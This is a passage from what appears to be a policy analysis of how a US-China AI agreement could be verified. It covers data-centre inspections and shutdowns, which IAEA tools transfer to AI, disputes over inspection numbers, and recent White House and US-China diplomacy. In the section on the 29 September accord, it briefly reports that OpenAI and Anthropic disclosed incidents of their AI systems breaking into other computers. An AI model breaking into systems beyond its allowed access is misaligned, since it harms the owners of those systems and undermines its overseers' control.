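Governments that wanted a reliable agreement today could not wait for the pilots. IFP expects they would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, and warns that "pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing. The draft treaty by MIRI's researchers combines inspections with shutdowns. It provides for continuous verification at declared sites, but if available methods cannot show that the chips are doing permitted work, the operator must switch them off while inspectors confirm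 that they stay off.

Inspectors who are present around the clock can make sure nobody removes chips, lays new cables or opens the power meters. They cannot see what the chips are computing, but they could make large training runs difficult by unplugging the fast links between servers. The site could still answer customers' questions without those links, because a server with eight H100s has enough memory to run a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. But methods such as DiLoCo can train models over slow connections, so the inspectors would have to restrict slow connections too.

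Staffing one inspection post day and night requires about five people. If each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database had ten posts, the verifier would need about 4,800 inspectors, and they would cover less than half of the world's AI capacity.

Chips that are switched off are much easier to check. A meter on the building's supply would be enough, because one megawatt of unexplained power could run only about 690 H100s. Thermal satellites could provide a second check from outside. But the shutdown would also stop permitted work at the site, and the idle equipment would lose value. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the 15.1 gigawatts in Epoch AI's database cost about $570 billion, two thirds of it for servers and networking. If that equipment lasts five years, its owners would lose more than $200 million a day. Two days of these losses would pay for the larger of RAND's secure data centres, so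 governments that expect to need a pause have a strong financial reason to fund the pilots first.

A shutdown would also make undeclared sites more valuable, because their owners' competitors would all have stopped.

### Rival states or an international agency

The United States and China could inspect each other, or they could leave the job to an agency like the IAEA.

| | Rival states | International agency |
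|---|---|---|
| Trust | Each side trusts its own inspectors, but other countries may doubt their accusations | Findings carry more weight abroad, but each side may suspect some of the staff |
| Intelligence | Inspectors can use their own country's secret sources | The agency depends on what governments choose to share |
| Speed | One government can decide to act | Members may have to agree first |
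| Secrets | The main competitor's experts enter the site | Competitors stay outside, but staff from many countries could leak |

A small body run jointly by the two rivals would be a compromise between the strongest argument for an agency, which is secrecy, and the strongest argument against one, which is intelligence. Daley (2026) outlines such a body in the War on the Rocks essay *Proving the Negative*. Under the agreement it would serve, both countries would declare any training run above a set size in advance. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly governed secretariat would receive only specified records, compare them with chip inventories, and request access to a site when the evidence pointed to a violation.

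This agreement would require much less than MIRI's draft treaty, which bans large training runs. Both sides could keep developing AI, and each would get a warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks the two governments could plausibly want this if neither expected a temporary lead to become permanent.

Two countries could set up a joint body faster than a world agency, but they could not verify everything on their own. IFP notes that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing in other countries. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. Inspectors limited to American and Chinese territory would have missed that run, so countries that host such data centres would have to join early. IFP suggests that the existing network of national AI institutes work with China's counterpart on common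 verification methods, which could prepare host countries to take part.

### Which nuclear tools transfer to AI

The IAEA compares what a country reports, what its own inspectors measure, and what it learns from public sources and other governments. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the agency uses for this and looked for a counterpart in AI. The study discusses three of them in detail:

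| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Records of model releases, chip shipments, patents and company announcements | High | Needs no government's or company's consent |
| Voluntary reports | Companies publish their computing use, audits and incidents | Medium | Depends on their goodwill |
| Itemised inventory | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low | Needs a body with the power to demand it |

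The public database would be the easiest to copy. The IAEA's software collects news, official publications, social media posts and scientific articles twice a day, labels them by country and facility, and estimates how relevant they are. Analysts then confirm or discard each item, which takes five minutes to an hour a day. Epoch AI's data centre database already does part of this job for AI.

These ratings measure how easy a tool would be to introduce, not how well it would catch cheating. A government running a secret programme would try to keep it out of the news and wouldn't report it voluntarily. The hardware inventory would be far more useful, because inspectors could compare it with chip sales and power use. Krawec gives it a low rating only because no organisation has the authority to demand one. The United States and China could solve this between themselves by giving a joint body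 that authority.

Tools that measure nuclear material do not work for verifying AI training. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation that instruments can identify, and handling them leaves particles that inspectors can collect. Once an operator has wiped a chip's memory, the chip carries no comparable trace of the models it has trained. Inspectors therefore have to monitor the work as it happens or obtain records that the operator cannot alter.

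The IAEA's timetable would not suit AI either. The agency reviews each country roughly once a year, and under one common type of agreement countries also report once a year. A 90-day training run could start and finish between two reviews. The agency's voluntary scheme allows quarterly or monthly reports, but a third of the run could be over before even a monthly report arrived.

Cross-checking different kinds of information transfers well to AI. Krawec recommends combining public sources, company reports and independent measurements, and suggests starting with an international research programme on verification instead of a new treaty organisation. The programme could be part of an existing body, such as the OECD's Global Partnership for AI, and develop the technical standards that inspectors would later need.

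### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that would have required inspections.

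Daley argues that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than a figure from a technical expert. Inspectors could also use their visits to spy.

An AI agreement could easily run into the same dispute. In the earlier example, screening 2,000 industrial sites produced about 20 false leads. If the method also flagged the real data centre, the verifier would have 21 sites to visit:

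3 inspections: 3 ÷ 21 ≈ 14%

7 inspections: 7 ÷ 21 ≈ 33%

An American official could say that three inspections would miss the site six times out of seven. A Chinese official could reply that seven inspections would probably miss it too, and that at least six of them would take foreign inspectors into innocent factories. Both would be right, and they could not calculate which number to accept.

Better detection would make the number of inspections matter less. The closer examination described earlier would leave about two suspects, so three inspections would normally be enough to visit both, and four more would add almost nothing. Research on verification can therefore make an agreement easier to negotiate and enforce. The United States funded similar research through Project Vela, a military programme to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty. IFP wants the Pentagon's research agency,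 DARPA, to do the same for AI.

However, better analysis also lets inspectors learn more from each visit, which could lead a country to offer fewer visits. Daley also notes that the comparison with nuclear weapons is limited. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were equal and that each could destroy the other. A country that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly on power may have no such reason to accept limits, and verification cannot create one.

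### Four objections

Access that reassures one country can also enable espionage, by showing it another country's weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. The proposed safeguard is to release as little as possible, with agreed records for routine checks, trusted clusters for secret files, and site visits only when there is evidence of a violation.

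A list of declared data centres would also be a list of military targets. Much of that information is already public, as Epoch AI's database shows, but the locations of military data centres are more sensitive. A joint body could keep declarations confidential, as the IAEA does. The parties could also promise not to attack declared sites. India and Pakistan have such an agreement for their nuclear installations and have exchanged lists of them every year since 1992. Such a promise might not survive a major war, so some governments would probably still refuse to declare military sites.

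**Concentrated power.** A body that can inspect every large data centre could favour one country's companies or extend its authority to work unrelated to the agreement. IFP warns against setting up a regulator that someone could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Joint control would make it harder for one government to take over the body. Daley also proposes that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a serious violation and what happens next, which would leave the staff less room to invent new offences. If these safeguards failed, inspectors could do less damage if they did not control the off-switch.

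Verification could burden hospitals, universities and small companies, which use AI chips for work that no agreement is meant to stop. IFP would restrict only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and would avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. A threshold of thousands of chips would exempt most ordinary users until better training methods lead governments to lower it.

### The White House accord of 29 September

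The United States already has a voluntary AI safety accord that includes outside audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump met technology executives at the White House, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems do what their designers intended. They also promised to try to prevent their systems from breaking into other computers, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported such incidents. Trump also signed the accord, compared it to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

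The accord is voluntary and concerns how the companies' own systems behave. Its reported terms set no limit on computing, require no list of chips or data centres, and give other countries no right to inspect. An auditor could confirm that a model works as intended without learning whether its developer has a second, undeclared data centre. The accord places no obligation on China, and China could not rely on it as evidence of American restraint.

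It could still be useful preparation, because companies would get used to outside auditors and the auditors would learn how to examine advanced systems without exposing secrets. IFP thinks that if the government made the rules compulsory, it might be able to enforce them at home by threatening legal action, without new technology. However, the rules would not bind Chinese companies.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

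The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but their public statements do not mention verification. China's Commerce Ministry said that a first dialogue took place during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

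The incident channel is supposed to let either government warn the other quickly about a serious problem with its own models. By 17 November neither side had said publicly who would staff it, what counted as an incident or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without such rules, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The channel also depends on each government to report its own problems and gives the other no way to check.

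When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, although he said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. Xi's position sounds closer to an international agreement, but general support for cooperation falls far short of admitting foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres.

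The most concrete result concerned weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of the checks on chips and data centres could verify compliance, because a weapon's computing looks much the same whether or not an officer approves the strike.

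The same week, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare for an agreement that neither government has to commit to yet. The two sides could develop common guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research, and discuss which verification methods they would accept and whether they or a third party should carry out the audits. American and Chinese companies both signed voluntary safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which is a modest precedent. Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to a headline in The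 Straits Times.

IFP also wants tighter chip controls, which it thinks could help extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. It argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. But Daley points out that a country with a large and possibly decisive lead has little reason to accept monitoring. If the controls work as well as IFP hopes, they may make China more interested in an agreement and the United States less so.
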